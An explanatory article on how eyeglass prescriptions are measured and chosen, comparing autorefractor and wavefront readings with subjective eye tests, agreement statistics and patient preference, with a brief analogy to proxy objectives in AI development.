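# Machine-measured prescriptions, the glasses people accept, and what the gap means for AI objectives

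## How a pair of glasses is measured, tested and prescribed

Glasses correct refractive error, a focusing fault that blurs the image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. An autorefractor can measure this error in seconds while the patient looks at a target, typically by sending infrared light into the eye and analysing the light that returns. Optometrists usually check the reading against what the patient reports seeing, and sometimes adjust the result further before they order lenses. Some patients still bring the finished glasses back. The lens a patient ends up wearing can therefore differ from the one that best focuses the eye.

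### Reading a prescription

*Your prescription explained*, a patients' guide from the British Association of Optometrists (AOP), describes four common kinds of refractive error. In myopia, or short sight, light focuses in front of the retina and distant objects blur. In hypermetropia, or long sight, light focuses behind the retina and near objects blur most. An eye with astigmatism has no single focus, often because its front surface curves like a rugby ball. Presbyopia is the stiffening of the eye's internal lens, which most people notice in their early forties when small print becomes hard to read. Until then, the lens can change shape to add focusing power, a process called accommodation. A young long-sighted person can use accommodation to cancel the error and may see distant objects sharply without glasses.

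The power of a lens in dioptres (D) is the reciprocal of its focal length in metres. A +2.00 D lens focuses parallel light half a metre away, and a +4.00 D lens focuses it a quarter of a metre away. Minus lenses spread light, so a short-sighted person who sees nothing clearly beyond half a metre needs about a −2.00 D lens to see the horizon clearly. Prescriptions usually come in steps of 0.25 D.

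A typical prescription for one eye is −3.00 / −1.00 × 30, which an optician would read as "minus three, minus one, axis thirty". The sphere, −3.00 D, is the power the lens has in every direction. The cylinder, −1.00 D, is the extra power that corrects the astigmatism, and the axis is the cylinder's angle in degrees from the horizontal. The cylinder adds no power along its axis and its full power at right angles to it, so this lens has a power of −3.00 D along the 30° line and −4.00 D along the 120° line.

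Those three numbers suit a lens maker but make arithmetic awkward. Two cylinders at axes 5 and 175 lie only ten degrees apart, yet the average of 5 and 175 is 90, which is nearly at right angles to both. The same lens also has two spellings, because some prescribers start from the other direction and write −4.00 / +1.00 × 120. Thibos, Wheeler and Horner (1997), in *Power vectors*, removed both difficulties. They showed that any such lens equals a plain sphere plus two cross-cylinders (lenses with equal and opposite powers at right angles), one set at 0° and the other at 45°. With S for sphere, C for cylinder and a for axis, the powers of the three parts are:

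M = S + C/2

J0 = −(C/2) cos 2a

J45 = −(C/2) sin 2a

M is the average power of the lens, J0 is the astigmatism along the horizontal and vertical, and J45 is the oblique astigmatism. The angle is doubled because rotating a cylinder by 180° leaves it unchanged. For −3.00 / −1.00 × 30, M is −3.00 − 0.50 = −3.50 D, J0 is 0.50 × cos 60° = +0.25 D, and J45 is 0.50 × sin 60° = +0.43 D. The other way of writing the prescription gives the same three values. Researchers can subtract and average prescriptions in this form, and nearly every comparison of machines with eye tests relies on it.

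### From the machine reading to the wearer's verdict

People use "my prescription" to mean what the machine measured, the result of the eye test, or what the optometrist ordered. None of these is enough to tell whether the glasses suit the wearer. A hypothetical patient illustrates how much these figures can differ. She is short-sighted, and her eyes have changed since she bought her last pair.

| | Prescription | M | J0 | J45 |
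|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual prescription (her old glasses) | −2.50 / −0.50 × 30 | −2.75 | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| Machine reading | −3.25 / −1.25 × 35 | −3.88 | +0.21 | +0.59 |
| Subjective refraction | −3.00 / −1.00 × 30 | −3.50 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| Issued prescription | −2.75 / −0.75 × 30 | −3.13 | +0.19 | +0.32 |

The machine reading is an objective refraction. *Retinal Image Simulation of Subjective Refraction Techniques* (Perches, Collados and Ares, 2016) uses that term for any measurement that ignores the patient's judgement and relies on criteria fixed beforehand by an examiner or an algorithm. Practitioners long did this by hand with a retinoscope, sweeping a light across the pupil and judging how the reflection moved. *Accuracy, speed and repeatability of the voice assisted subjective refractor (VASR)* (Kabat, Lievens and colleagues, 2019) traces the automatic version to Collins, who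 in 1937 described an infrared "Electronic Refractionometer" and promised an accuracy independent of the "mental reactions of the patient". Working commercial devices did not appear until the 1970s, when Bausch & Lomb's Ophthalmetron competed with the Dioptron and the 6600 Autorefractor. All three used infrared light, but they worked on different optical principles.

Collins's selling point was also a limitation. An objective refraction measures only the eye's optics, but vision also depends on the brain. *Evaluation of the Performance of Algorithm-Based Methods for Subjective Refraction* (2020) gives this as the reason the eye test decides the final correction. *Effect of six different autorefractor designs on the precision and accuracy* (2022) names accommodation and each person's sensitivity to blur among the factors that have kept autorefractors from replacing the eye test. An eye that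 accommodates during the measurement appears more short-sighted than it is. Salah-Mabed, Péan and Gatinel (2026), in *Evaluation of a New Algorithm‐Based Approach in Subjective Refraction*, add that the instruments don't account for whether the patient is comfortable using both eyes together. So most clinics use the reading as a starting point, which saves time in the eye test that follows.

That test produces the subjective refraction. The examiner asks the patient to compare lenses and say which is clearer, working through sphere, axis and cylinder in a set order. The examiner usually stops at what Perches and colleagues call "maximum plus to best visual acuity", the most positive, or least negative, lens that still lets the patient read the smallest letters she can. Researchers generally treat this result as the gold standard and judge autorefractors by how closely they match it. But it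 also has errors, since two examiners can reach different lenses for the same eye.

The prescriber may still order something other than the measured prescription. Salah-Mabed and colleagues give the case of a 26-year-old who had never worn glasses and whose algorithm-assisted eye test came out at about +4.00 D in the right eye and +3.75 D in the left. At that age a person can usually accommodate by far more than 4 D, and this patient had presumably been compensating that way for years. Nobody involved doubted the measurement, but the software's report recommended increasing the correction in stages rather than prescribing it in full, because the patient would probably not tolerate the measured lenses. The invented patient's issued prescription is also partial, halfway between her old glasses and her subjective refraction.

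British professional guidance also treats the order as a separate decision. The College of Optometrists tells its members to prescribe new glasses, or recommend a change, only when it is in the patient's best interests, and to record the benefit they expect from any small change. That benefit can depend on the lens power. Moving reading glasses from +1.00 to +1.25 D may help a good deal, while going from +8.00 to +8.25 D is likely to do much less, and at very high powers the difference can fall within manufacturing tolerances. Optometrists in Britain must also issue the prescription, or a statement that the patient needs none, immediately after the sight test, before the patient has worn the lenses for a day.

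The last result is the wearer's response to the glasses, not a lens power, and it emerges only through wear. After some days or weeks of adaptation, the wearer keeps using the glasses, stops wearing them, or goes back with a complaint. Optometrists call such a return a non-tolerance and the repeat examination a recheck.

### Measuring sharpness and agreement

LogMAR (logarithm of the minimum angle of resolution), one of two scales that recur in the evidence, measures how sharply a person sees. The score is the base-ten logarithm of the finest detail a person can make out, in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). Someone who can make out detail of one minute scores 0.0, equivalent to 6/6 on the older Snellen scale, or 20/20 in American notation. Someone who can only make out detail twice that size scores 0.3, or 6/12. Lower scores are better, and good eyes score below zero.

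The scale came with a new letter chart that Bailey and Lovie designed in 1976. Every row has five equally legible letters, and the letters shrink by 0.1 log unit from one row to the next (*A history of visual acuity testing and optotypes*). Each line is therefore worth 0.10 and each letter 0.02, the values that NHS Scotland's *Conversion Table for LogMAR to Snellen's Equivalent* (2022) gives clinics. A patient who reads the whole 0.1 line and three letters of the 0.0 line scores 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04.

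A one-letter difference in a single patient is hard to tell from chance. In *Comparison of best corrected visual acuity estimates*, 42 people aged 55 to 93 read a standard chart of this type twice, usually a few days apart, and the differences between their two scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 logMAR, or between four and five letters. Many of them had poor sight, and scores from healthy young eyes may vary less. A difference of one letter can be detected in averages over large groups. Durr, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of eyeglass prescriptions from a low-cost wavefront autorefractor*, tested 708 people at an Indian eye hospital and a rural clinic with trial lenses set to a machine reading and to a subjective refraction, in random order. (The team had ties to PlenOptika, which was developing the machine.) Mean acuity was 0.30 logMAR without correction, −0.02 with the machine's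 lenses, an improvement of sixteen letters, and −0.04 with those from the eye test, an improvement of seventeen.

Limits of agreement measure how far apart two methods land on the same person. The statisticians Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed them because medical researchers kept using the correlation coefficient for this purpose, which it does not serve. Five invented eyes are far too few for a real study but enough for the arithmetic:

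| Eye | Subjective M | Machine M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.00 | −6.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −3.50 | −3.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | +2.00 | +2.00 | 0.00 |

The mean difference, or bias, is −0.25 D, which means the machine's readings are on average one step too short-sighted. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.31 D. The limits of agreement are the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, here −0.85 D to +0.35 D, and about 95% of the differences fall inside that range if they follow a normal distribution. The correlation between the two columns is 0.999 because the eyes range over 8 D, so even an error of 0.75 D, which the owner of eye 1 might well notice, barely lowers it.

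Real data show the same pattern. Durr and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 for M and a bias of only −0.09 D, well under one prescription step, but limits of agreement from −1.47 D to +1.30 D. A machine can be nearly right on average and still be wrong by more than a dioptre for a particular patient. Bland and Altman advise researchers to decide in advance how narrow the limits need to be, which is a matter of judgement. They also point out that a method that gives inconsistent results when repeated cannot agree closely with any other, so some of the disagreement between an autorefractor and an eye test comes from variation in the eye test. When Salah-Mabed and colleagues compared two eye tests, one led by an expert and one by an algorithm, the limits for M were still −0.54 D to +0.56 D.

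### Proxy, target, acceptance and preference

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want, which is the target. The focus that an autorefractor calculates is a proxy for good glasses. The number of letters a patient can read in a darkened room is also a proxy, although it depends partly on her own perception. The wearer's acceptance may be another, because people can be content with lenses that serve them badly. A clinic might still choose acceptance as its target, on the reasonable ground that glasses correct nothing if they aren't worn.

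Acceptance here means a user's decision whether to keep and use one given thing after trying it. Preference means a choice between two or more things. It ranks them, but even the top-ranked one may be unacceptable. Suppose the short-sighted patient in the first table tries both the machine's lens and the eye-test lens, and prefers the eye-test lens. If the optician had made up only the machine's lens, she might have worn it for a month without complaint and kept it, accepting the lens she did not prefer. She might also choose the stronger of two lenses because the letters look crisper, then return it two weeks later because it gives her a headache.

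Of the 708 people whom Durr and colleagues tested, 42% preferred the lenses from the eye test, 33% preferred the machine's, and 25% had no preference. The participants compared trial lenses on the spot and took neither pair home, so these figures show which lenses they preferred, but not how many would have rejected glasses made to the machine reading. In an earlier trial, cited in the same paper, people did wear their glasses, and after three weeks about twice as many still preferred the eye-test prescription as preferred the one straight from the autorefractor.

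A machine can measure which lens should give the best focus, but people do not always keep that lens. Measurement error could explain this, the eye test may capture something that focus leaves out, or people may simply favour what they are used to. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Developers of AI systems meant to satisfy users face a similar problem. They train and test on quantities they can measure, such as benchmark scores or users' ratings of single answers, but they want a system that people will go on using and be well served by. In eye care, the difference between the machine's measurement and the lens people choose can itself be measured, and researchers have sent people home with both the machine-measured pair and the eye-test pair to see which they would choose. What AI developers can learn from this depends on which explanation holds and whether the same causes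 affect how people judge an AI's answers.

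## What the machine optimises and how far it lands from the eye test

An autorefractor needs a rule for which lens is best to turn the light returning from the eye into a prescription. Vision scientists have proposed dozens of these rules, and two widely used ones can give results more than 0.25 D apart for the same eye. Part of the gap between a machine and an eye test can therefore come from the maker's choice of rule.

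### From infrared light to a wavefront

Many current autorefractors are wavefront sensors. Thibos (2012), in *Transcript of 2012 Prentice Lecture by Dr Larry Thibos*, traces the idea to 1619, when Scheiner described a disc that isolated two rays of light to find an eye's focusing error. The modern instrument isolates many rays at once. It projects a narrow beam onto a small spot on the retina, and some of that light reflects back out through the pupil. If the eye is relaxed and has perfect distance focus, the rays emerge parallel, and the wavefront, a surface at right angles to all of them, is flat. Short sight curves the wavefront into a bowl, and astigmatism makes the bowl steeper in one direction than in another.

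A grid of tiny lenses divides the light leaving the eye into small beams, and each beam forms a spot on a camera sensor. The spot moves sideways where the wavefront tilts. The software converts these shifts into slopes and joins the slopes into a map of the whole wavefront. *Repeatability of Aberrometry-Based Automated Subjective Refraction in Healthy and Keratoconus Subjects* reports that the Eye Refract, a French machine that measures both eyes at once, uses light with a wavelength of 800 nanometres and lenses spaced 0.1 mm apart. Some other autorefractors work from the size of an image on the retina instead.

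Infrared light doesn't dazzle the patient, but the eye focuses it further back than visible light, and some of it reflects from tissue behind the retina. The software has to convert the infrared result into one for visible light, and an error in that conversion shifts the prescription.

To choose a lens, the software first breaks the map down into standard shapes called Zernike polynomials. One is defocus, which a plain spherical lens corrects, and two more describe astigmatism. Most of the others are flaws that ordinary glasses cannot remove. The most important of these here is spherical aberration, which makes light passing through the edge of the pupil focus at a different distance from light passing through the centre. An eye with spherical aberration has no single focus, so any ordinary lens leaves some blur, and the rule used to choose the lens determines which blur remains.

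### Three ways to choose the lens

The least-squares rule picks the lens that matches the measured wavefront most closely over the whole pupil, by minimising the root-mean-square (RMS) error between them. Paraxial curvature matching fits only the curvature at the pupil's centre. Jaskulski, Martínez-Finkelshtein and López-Gil (2017), in *New Objective Refraction Metric Based on Sphere Fitting to the Wavefront*, give formulas for both. If c20 is the amount of defocus and c40 the amount of spherical aberration, both in micrometres, and r is the pupil's radius in millimetres, the average lens power M in dioptres is:

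Least squares: M = −4√3 c20 / r²

Curvature matching: M = (−4√3 c20 + 12√5 c40) / r²

(The full curvature formula also has a sixth-order term, which is usually very small in human eyes.)

The extra term comes from the shape of spherical aberration. Its height is proportional to 6ρ⁴ − 6ρ² + 1, where ρ is the distance from the pupil's centre as a fraction of the pupil's radius. Near the centre, the ρ⁴ part almost vanishes and the −6ρ² part curves the surface just as defocus does, so curvature matching includes that curve as focusing error. Over the full pupil, the ρ⁴ part cancels the defocus from the −6ρ² part, so the least-squares answer leaves it out.

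An eye might have a pupil radius of 3 mm, 2.60 micrometres of defocus and 0.10 micrometres of spherical aberration. Least squares gives −4 × 1.732 × 2.60 / 9, or −2.00 D. Curvature matching adds 12 × 2.236 × 0.10 / 9, or 0.30 D, which gives −1.70 D. After rounding to the nearest available lens, a machine using least squares would print −2.00 D and one using curvature matching would print −1.75 D, even though their measurements of the eye's optics are identical.

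The difference between the two rules depends on pupil size. Spherical aberration falls with the fourth power of the pupil's radius, so if the same eye's pupil shrinks to a radius of 2 mm, its aberration drops to about 0.02 micrometres and the two rules come within 0.13 D of each other. In the eyes that Jaskulski and colleagues analysed, the rules predicted the eye test result about equally well up to that radius, with average errors below 0.1 D. At larger radii, the average error of the older rules could exceed 0.25 D.

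The visual Strehl ratio belongs to a different family of rules, which score the image on the retina. From the wavefront, the software computes how the eye would image a single point of light. It then adds a virtual lens, recomputes the image, and repeats this until it finds the lens with the highest score. The ordinary Strehl ratio is the peak brightness of that image divided by the peak in an optically perfect eye with the same pupil. The visual version, as *Modeling refractive correction strategies in keratoconus* defines it, first weights the image by the nervous system's sensitivity to detail of different sizes:

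Visual Strehl ratio = (weighted sum over the eye's image of a point) / (the same sum for a perfect eye)

This takes more computing. Jaskulski and colleagues put one version at about half a second, a thousand times longer than the fitting formulas.

The size of an optical error is a poor guide to how blurred things look. Chen, Singer and colleagues (2005) showed this in *Image Metrics for Predicting Subjective Image Quality*, using a deformable mirror that could cancel the flaws of a person's eye and substitute others. When they gave two people 0.5 micrometres of defocus, both improved the picture by adding spherical aberration, 0.18 micrometres on average, even though this raises the RMS error from 0.50 to 0.53 micrometres.

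In a larger experiment by Chen and colleagues, six people looked at a pattern of sharp edges through the optical flaws of 59 patients who had had laser eye surgery. For each patient's flaws, they adjusted a second view, blurred by defocus alone, until the two looked equally blurred. RMS error predicted their average settings with a correlation of only 0.49, and the ordinary Strehl ratio with 0.46. A measure called neural sharpness, which adds a simple model of blur in the nervous system, reached 0.79. Chen and colleagues had tuned that model to the same data, which inflates its correlation, and two purely optical measures of how far the light spreads reached 0.78 and 0.77. The experiment did not test the visual Strehl ratio. Neural sharpness predicted some people's settings badly, with correlations for individuals ranging from 0.34 to 0.77.

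The participants also complained that the task was hard, because two pictures could match in overall blur and still look different. Some flaws lower the contrast but keep edges crisp, while others do the reverse. Thibos describes the same trade-off when an eye with spherical aberration looks through different lenses. Focusing the central rays makes letters clearer but paler, while focusing the outer rays makes them darker and less legible. He concludes that "which is better?" has no single true answer, since a patient could judge by sharpness, contrast or how the letters ought to look. He defines the better image as the one that supports better visual performance, which makes the problem measurable but is still a choice of criterion.

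### The biased endpoint

*Accuracy and precision of objective refraction from wavefront aberrations* (Thibos, Hong and colleagues, 2004) compared 33 such methods with conventional eye tests on 200 eyes. The average error in focus ranged from −0.50 D to +0.25 D across the methods, a spread of three prescription steps. The 95% limits of agreement for focus ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 D. The methods were much more accurate for astigmatism, which all but one predicted to within an eighth of a dioptre on average.

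Curvature matching, which uses only the centre of the pupil, predicted the average power most accurately. Least squares uses the whole pupil and was among the least accurate, with predictions roughly 0.4 D too short-sighted. Thibos and colleagues argue that curvature matching did well because it is biased in the same direction as the eye test.

The eye test's bias comes from depth of focus, the range of lens powers over which a person notices no loss of sharpness. Suppose the eye in the worked example sees best through −2.00 D but reads the smallest letters equally well through anything from −2.25 to −1.75 D. Under the maximum-plus rule, the examiner stops at −1.75 D, the most positive lens in that range. With this lens the eye focuses most sharply on objects 4 metres away, and the horizon is at the far limit of what it can see clearly. A machine that found the optical optimum, −2.00 D, would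 therefore appear 0.25 D too negative when compared with the eye test. Curvature matching gives −1.70 D for this eye and would appear nearly perfect.

"Accuracy" in these comparisons therefore means agreement with an examiner's stopping rule, and a method that found the sharpest lens every time would score badly. The rule is there to keep a young patient from accommodating through a lens that is too negative. Because the two procedures have different target lenses, a disagreement of this kind doesn't show that the machine mismeasured the eye or that the patient perceived something the machine missed.

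Developers can bring a machine's prescriptions closer to eye-test results by calibrating it against them. Jaskulski and colleagues devised a rule that matches the wavefront at the pupil's centre and at a chosen distance from it. They picked the distance that gave the smallest average error against the eye tests of 308 eyes, then checked the result on another 200. For pupils above 2 mm in radius, the best distance was about 2 mm. For the eye in the example, this gives −1.83 D, between the two older answers. *Using Artificial Intelligence and Novel Polynomials to Predict Subjective Refraction* (2020) applies machine learning to predict the eye-test result. A machine calibrated this way reproduces the average effect of the eye test's stopping rule, whether or not its designers think that rule is right.

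Calibration cannot make the same correction suit everyone, because depth of focus varies between people. Depth of focus depends partly on pupil size, which a machine can measure, and partly on the brain. "For the same retinal image, two different persons can have different tolerance for aberrations," the optical scientist Pablo Artal says in O’hEineachain’s report in *Adaptive Optics*. A person who tolerates a lot of blur will reach a more positive endpoint than the optics alone would predict.

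Some evidence also suggests that the rule matters less than this argument implies. In *Evaluation of image quality metrics for the prediction of subjective best focus*, Kilintari, Pallikaris and colleagues (2010) compared ten image-quality measures with eye tests done with the focusing muscle paralysed, and all ten did about equally well. They suspected that the real limit was the conversion from infrared to visible light. They compared only image-quality measures, so their results don't show how much these differ from the two fitting rules.

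If the eye test deliberately stops short of the sharpest lens, some people might prefer a lens that a machine has optimised for sharpness. Researchers tested this on 40 eyes of 20 people, using the visual Strehl ratio to choose sphere, cylinder and axis together. In the 36 short-sighted eyes, both the machine-chosen and eye-test lenses gave an average acuity of −0.06 logMAR on a high-contrast chart, and acuity at low contrast was equivalent. But when people looked around freely with undilated pupils, they preferred the machine-chosen lens for 26 of these eyes (72%).

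The results of Durr and colleagues' much larger trial had instead tended to favour the eye-test lens. The participants and instruments differed, so the choice of rule may explain only part of the contrast, but different rules can produce different lenses and shouldn't be grouped together as "the machine's lens". The 72% also comes from few people, who compared the lenses briefly and with one eye at a time.

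The other four eyes were very long-sighted, and their owners habitually wore less correction than they needed. The lens selected using the visual Strehl ratio was more positive than the one from the eye test, but these people read fewer letters through it and preferred the eye-test lens. They were probably so used to accommodating that they could not fully relax their focus when the lens made the effort unnecessary, and the calculation did not account for that habit.

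### Focusing effort and fogging

Even a good rule gives the wrong lens if the eye accommodates, or focuses for near, while the machine measures it. Looking into a box a few centimetres away tends to cause this, even when lenses inside the box make the picture optically distant. The eye then measures as more short-sighted than it is, an error optometrists call instrument myopia.

Most machines discourage the eye from accommodating by fogging, which means adding positive power in front of the eye until the picture blurs. Accommodating would blur the picture further, so the eye tends to relax, and the machine then takes its reading. Other machines have an open view, so the patient looks through the instrument at something across the room. Eye drops that paralyse the focusing muscle are more thorough, but they make less difference in adults than in children.

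*Effect of six different autorefractor designs on the precision and accuracy* compared these designs on 55 people with an average age of 26. Their average power in the eye test was −0.83 D. The table gives each machine's average over two readings.

| Machine | Fogging | View | Average M (D) | Difference from eye test (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye Refract | Yes | Open | −0.85 | −0.02 |
| TONOREF III | Yes | Closed | −0.91 | −0.08 |
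| WaveAnalyzer 700 | Yes | Closed | −0.98 | −0.15 |
| HandyRef-K (handheld) | Yes | Closed | −1.03 | −0.20 |
| PlusoptiX A12C (handheld) | No | Open | −1.24 | −0.41 |
| NVision-K 5001 | No | Open | −0.68 | +0.15 |

On average, five of the six machines measured eyes as more short-sighted than the eye test did. The paper's text describes the sixth, the NVision, as erring in the same direction, but the paper's averages show the opposite. The two machines without fogging generally had the wider limits of agreement, and the researchers concluded that fogging mattered most and an open view came second. That ranking is tentative because there were only six machines, and they also differed in how they measured the eye. The Eye Refract, which came closest to the eye test on average, has both features. *Comparison of Two Wavefront Autorefractors* reports that it also uses curvature matching, so its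 small error may partly come from the bias it shares with the eye test.

### How far apart the results are

All but one of the averages in the table lie within a single prescription step of the eye test, but the differences for individuals varied much more. The limits of agreement for M spanned 1.50 D for the best machine, the WaveAnalyzer, and 2.60 D for the worst, the PlusoptiX. The WaveAnalyzer's result may overstate its agreement with the eye test, because the examiner used its reading as the starting point for every test.

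Variation in the eye test accounts for part of this spread, but the machines also contribute a good deal. In *Effect of Instrument Design and Technique on the Precision and Accuracy*, the same research group (Domínguez-Vicent, Al-Soboh and colleagues, 2020) measured 71 people with the Eye Refract, the NVision and the WaveAnalyzer, and gave 40 of them an eye test. The limits of agreement with the eye test were 1.00 D wide for the Eye Refract and 1.75 D wide for the NVision. The limits between one machine and another were about 2.00 D wide.

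The machines agreed with one another less well than with the eye test. If they had all measured the eye's optics correctly and the eye test added something that optics leaves out, they should have agreed better with one another. A width of 2.00 D is about what one would expect if the Eye Refract and the NVision each differed from the eye test independently, since √(1.00² + 1.75²) is 2.02. In these young and mostly healthy eyes, a large share of the disagreement between machine and eye test seems to come from the machines.

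A second reading from the same machine would not reveal all of this error, because a machine can be consistently wrong about a particular person. Each machine's repeat readings agreed to within about 0.65 D in 95% of cases, but readings from two different machines could differ by about 1 D in either direction.

More detailed optical measurement does not guarantee a closer match either. *Comparison of refractive assessment using Hartmann-Shack and ray-tracing wavefront aberrometry* (2026) compared an eye test with a conventional autorefractor and two aberrometers, which map the eye's finer optical flaws, in 60 adults aged 18 to 30. The autorefractor's readings were more short-sighted than the eye test results by 0.09 D in right eyes and 0.13 D in left eyes. The same differences were 0.33 and 0.40 D for one aberrometer and 0.50 and 0.70 D for the other. Yet a 2025 review, *Optical and Visual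 Diet in Myopia*, describes aberrometry as the method that comes closest to the eye test. Both can be right, because an aberrometer's result depends on the rule that turns its map into a lens and on how well the instrument keeps the eye relaxed.

The largest set of paired results comes from the Israeli air force. *Subjective versus objective refraction in healthy young adults* (Kozlov, Kinori and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,395 pilots and flight academy candidates, with an average age of 22, who had an eye test and a reading from one model of autorefractor at the same visit. The average powers were nearly the same, at −0.65 D by machine and −0.71 D by eye test, but the results for short-sighted and long-sighted people differed in opposite directions. People whom the machine classed as short-sighted averaged −1.47 D by machine and −1.18 D by eye test. Those it classed as long-sighted averaged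 +0.87 D by machine and −0.04 D by eye test, a difference of almost four prescription steps.

Kozlov and colleagues suggest that the long-sighted candidates accommodated more during the eye test because they were straining to read every letter in an examination that mattered to their careers. That is plausible, but the way the study grouped people would produce a similar pattern. It sorted them by the machine's reading, so an eye that the machine measured as too positive by chance was more likely to be put in the long-sighted group, and the eye test would then give a less positive result. The reverse would happen among the short-sighted. The figures do not show how much of the shift came from chance and how much from accommodation.

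The machine also found more astigmatism than the eye test, with an average cylinder of 0.91 D against 0.67 D. Kozlov and colleagues conclude that people preferred slightly less cylinder than the machine measured. Random error could also contribute, because their calculation treats cylinder power as a size, which can't be negative. If a machine measures an eye with no astigmatism twice and gets a J0 of +0.25 D and then −0.25 D, the average J0 is correctly zero, but the cylinder comes out as 0.50 D both times. In the air force data, the average J0 and J45 did not differ significantly between machine and eye test, but the machine's values were more scattered. This pattern is consistent with random error, but also with optometrists trimming the cylinder whenever the patient notices no benefit. Averaging J0 and J45 over several machine readings of each eye would help to distinguish the two explanations,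 because it would shrink a difference due to random error but not one due to a real preference for less cylinder.

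## How a patient's answers become a prescription, and how repeatable they are

People describe blur inconsistently, and many change their focus while they look at the chart. Both would cause errors if an examiner simply asked for a favourite lens, so the eye test splits the choice into small comparisons, and most of its steps are there to prevent a particular mistake. Even so, two competent examiners often arrive at different lenses for the same eye, which limits how closely any machine can match them.

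### The steps of the eye test

The examiner starts with a roughly correct prescription, usually from the machine reading or the patient's old glasses, because a patient can't usefully compare two lenses if the chart is very blurry through both. In the classical order described by Salah-Mabed and colleagues, the examiner then adjusts the sphere, the cylinder axis, the cylinder power, and the sphere again.

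The examiner first fogs the patient's view, as most autorefractors do, blurring it with positive power to guard against accommodation. The technique has been traced to research that the English physicist William Swaine published in 1925. The examiner then removes the extra power from one eye at a time, usually in steps of 0.25 D, and asks the patient to read the smallest letters she can. Suppose a 25-year-old reads her best line at −3.00 D. At −3.25 D she reads the same letters but says they look crisper. Under the maximum-plus rule, the examiner goes back to −3.00 D.

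Many examiners check this endpoint with the duochrome test, which shows black letters on a red and a green background. The eye bends green light more strongly than red, so green light focuses slightly further forward. The lens is too positive if the letters on red look clearer, and too negative if those on green do. The test shows whether the examiner stopped a step early or late, and it doesn't depend on how hard the patient tries to read small print. Accommodation skews the result, so the test works best after fogging.

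For astigmatism, the examiner uses a cross-cylinder in a technique that the American ophthalmologist Edward Jackson developed in 1907. Flipping this lens swaps its positive and negative powers. The patient says which position is clearer, and the examiner adjusts the axis or the cylinder until both look equally blurred. A cross-cylinder's average power is zero, so flipping it leaves M unchanged, which helps keep errors in the sphere out of the comparison. The patient's task is also easier, because she only has to judge whether two images match.

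The axis matters most when the cylinder is strong. A cylinder of power C that is θ degrees off axis leaves 2C sin θ of astigmatism uncorrected. A 10° error leaves 0.35 D with a 1.00 D cylinder, but only 0.09 D with a 0.25 D cylinder.

Balancing corrects for differences in how much each eye accommodates when tested alone. One eye may accommodate more than the other during testing, but in ordinary use the two accommodate together, so the mismatched lenses would leave one eye blurred whenever the other was sharp. Ohlendorf, Leube and Wahl (2020), in *Advancing Digital Workflows for Refractive Error Measurements*, used prisms to split a line of letters into two images, one for each eye. They blurred both images by 0.50 D and added positive power until the two looked equally blurred. They then removed the blur and adjusted the lenses for the best acuity with both eyes open.

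The distance to the chart can also change the result. The Association of British Dispensing Opticians (ABDO, 2012) notes that an eye must accommodate by 0.17 D to focus on a chart 6 metres away and by 0.33 D at 3 metres, and warns that testing in a short room can leave the patient with too much minus power. If fogging has fully relaxed the eye, however, the lens that focuses it at 3 metres is 0.33 D too positive for distant objects. Some optometrists adjust the final prescription for the chart distance.

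*Clinical evaluation of an automated subjective refraction method* (Otero, Aldaba and Pujol, 2018) describes software that runs a similar procedure. The patient first reports which way a letter E points, which has a right answer. The program then sorts candidate lenses by their distance from the most negative one, shows letters through the two lenses at the extremes for four seconds each, and asks which image is clearer. It halves the range according to the answer and repeats. The candidate spheres run from 0.50 D more negative than the starting lens to 1.50 D more positive, partly because machine readings tend to be too negative and partly because the maximum-plus rule favours positive power.

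### Why examiners lean towards positive power

Reading a letter chart reveals too much plus power but often not too much minus. Extra plus blurs distant letters, and accommodating makes the blur worse. With extra minus, a young person accommodates by the same amount and can still read the letters. In *Evaluation of the Performance of Algorithm-Based Methods for Subjective Refraction*, 68 adults aged 18 to 40 averaged −1.51 D by machine and −1.12 D in a standard eye test, a difference of about a step and a half, yet their average acuity was −0.18 logMAR with both lenses.

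The same study shows what fogging contributes. It included two algorithm-led tests that were otherwise similar, one with an initial fogging step and one without. The averages were −1.07 D with fogging and −1.30 D without. All the tests began from the machine reading of −1.51 D, so leaving out fogging moved the result about halfway back to the machine. (The differences among the methods were not statistically significant, so the size of this shift is uncertain.)

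People may prefer the excess minus, so asking which lens looks nicer would not solve the problem. Ohlendorf and colleagues, who had ties to the equipment's maker, Zeiss, tested 100 adults aged 20 to 78. One examiner refined each machine reading in two ways: by adjusting only the sphere, and by a full eye test that adjusted both the sphere and the cylinder. Both methods gave lenses about 0.35 D more positive than the machine's. The participants then viewed letters through all three lenses in quick succession, and 32% preferred the machine's lens, 31% the sphere-only lens, and 23% the lens from the full eye test.

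The machine's lead in that three-way choice was tiny, and 54% chose one of the two lenses the examiner had refined. But the machine's lens also did best when participants compared the lenses in pairs, where the other two could not split the vote. Ohlendorf and colleagues suggest that the lens's slightly more negative power gave the image on the retina more contrast, which short-sighted people especially like.

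The researchers also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the result, because every letter in the comparison was 0.1 logMAR in size. With the machine's lens, 96% of the eyes could read letters at least a line smaller, so most participants were judging how easy it was to read letters they could already make out. The researchers recommend testing with the smallest letters each person can read, or with natural scenes, since people wear glasses for daily life.

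The preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the maximum-plus rule stops short of the sharpest focus and a little more minus power may sharpen vision. Comparing age groups could help to separate the explanations. People over 60 have almost no accommodation left, so if they also preferred the more negative lens, it would probably be sharper for them. If only younger people preferred it, that would suggest they were accommodating to offset the excess minus power.

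The maximum-plus rule has limits. Otero and his co-authors note that some younger people need to accommodate to reach their best acuity, and that some long-sighted people accommodate so persistently that examiners need eye drops to find the full error. An examiner who prescribes too much plus power also blurs the patient's distance vision, which is a common cause of complaints.

### How far two eye tests differ

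*The effect of refractive error on optokinetic nystagmus* (Doustkouhi, Turnbull and Dakin, 2020) quotes two figures for the eye test's repeatability. When one practitioner repeats the test, the 95% limits are ±0.29 D, a figure from Rosenfield and Chiu (1995), whose single examiner tested 12 people on five occasions. The limits widen to ±0.55 D when different optometrists test the same patient, based on MacKenzie (2008), who had 40 optometrists test one 29-year-old.

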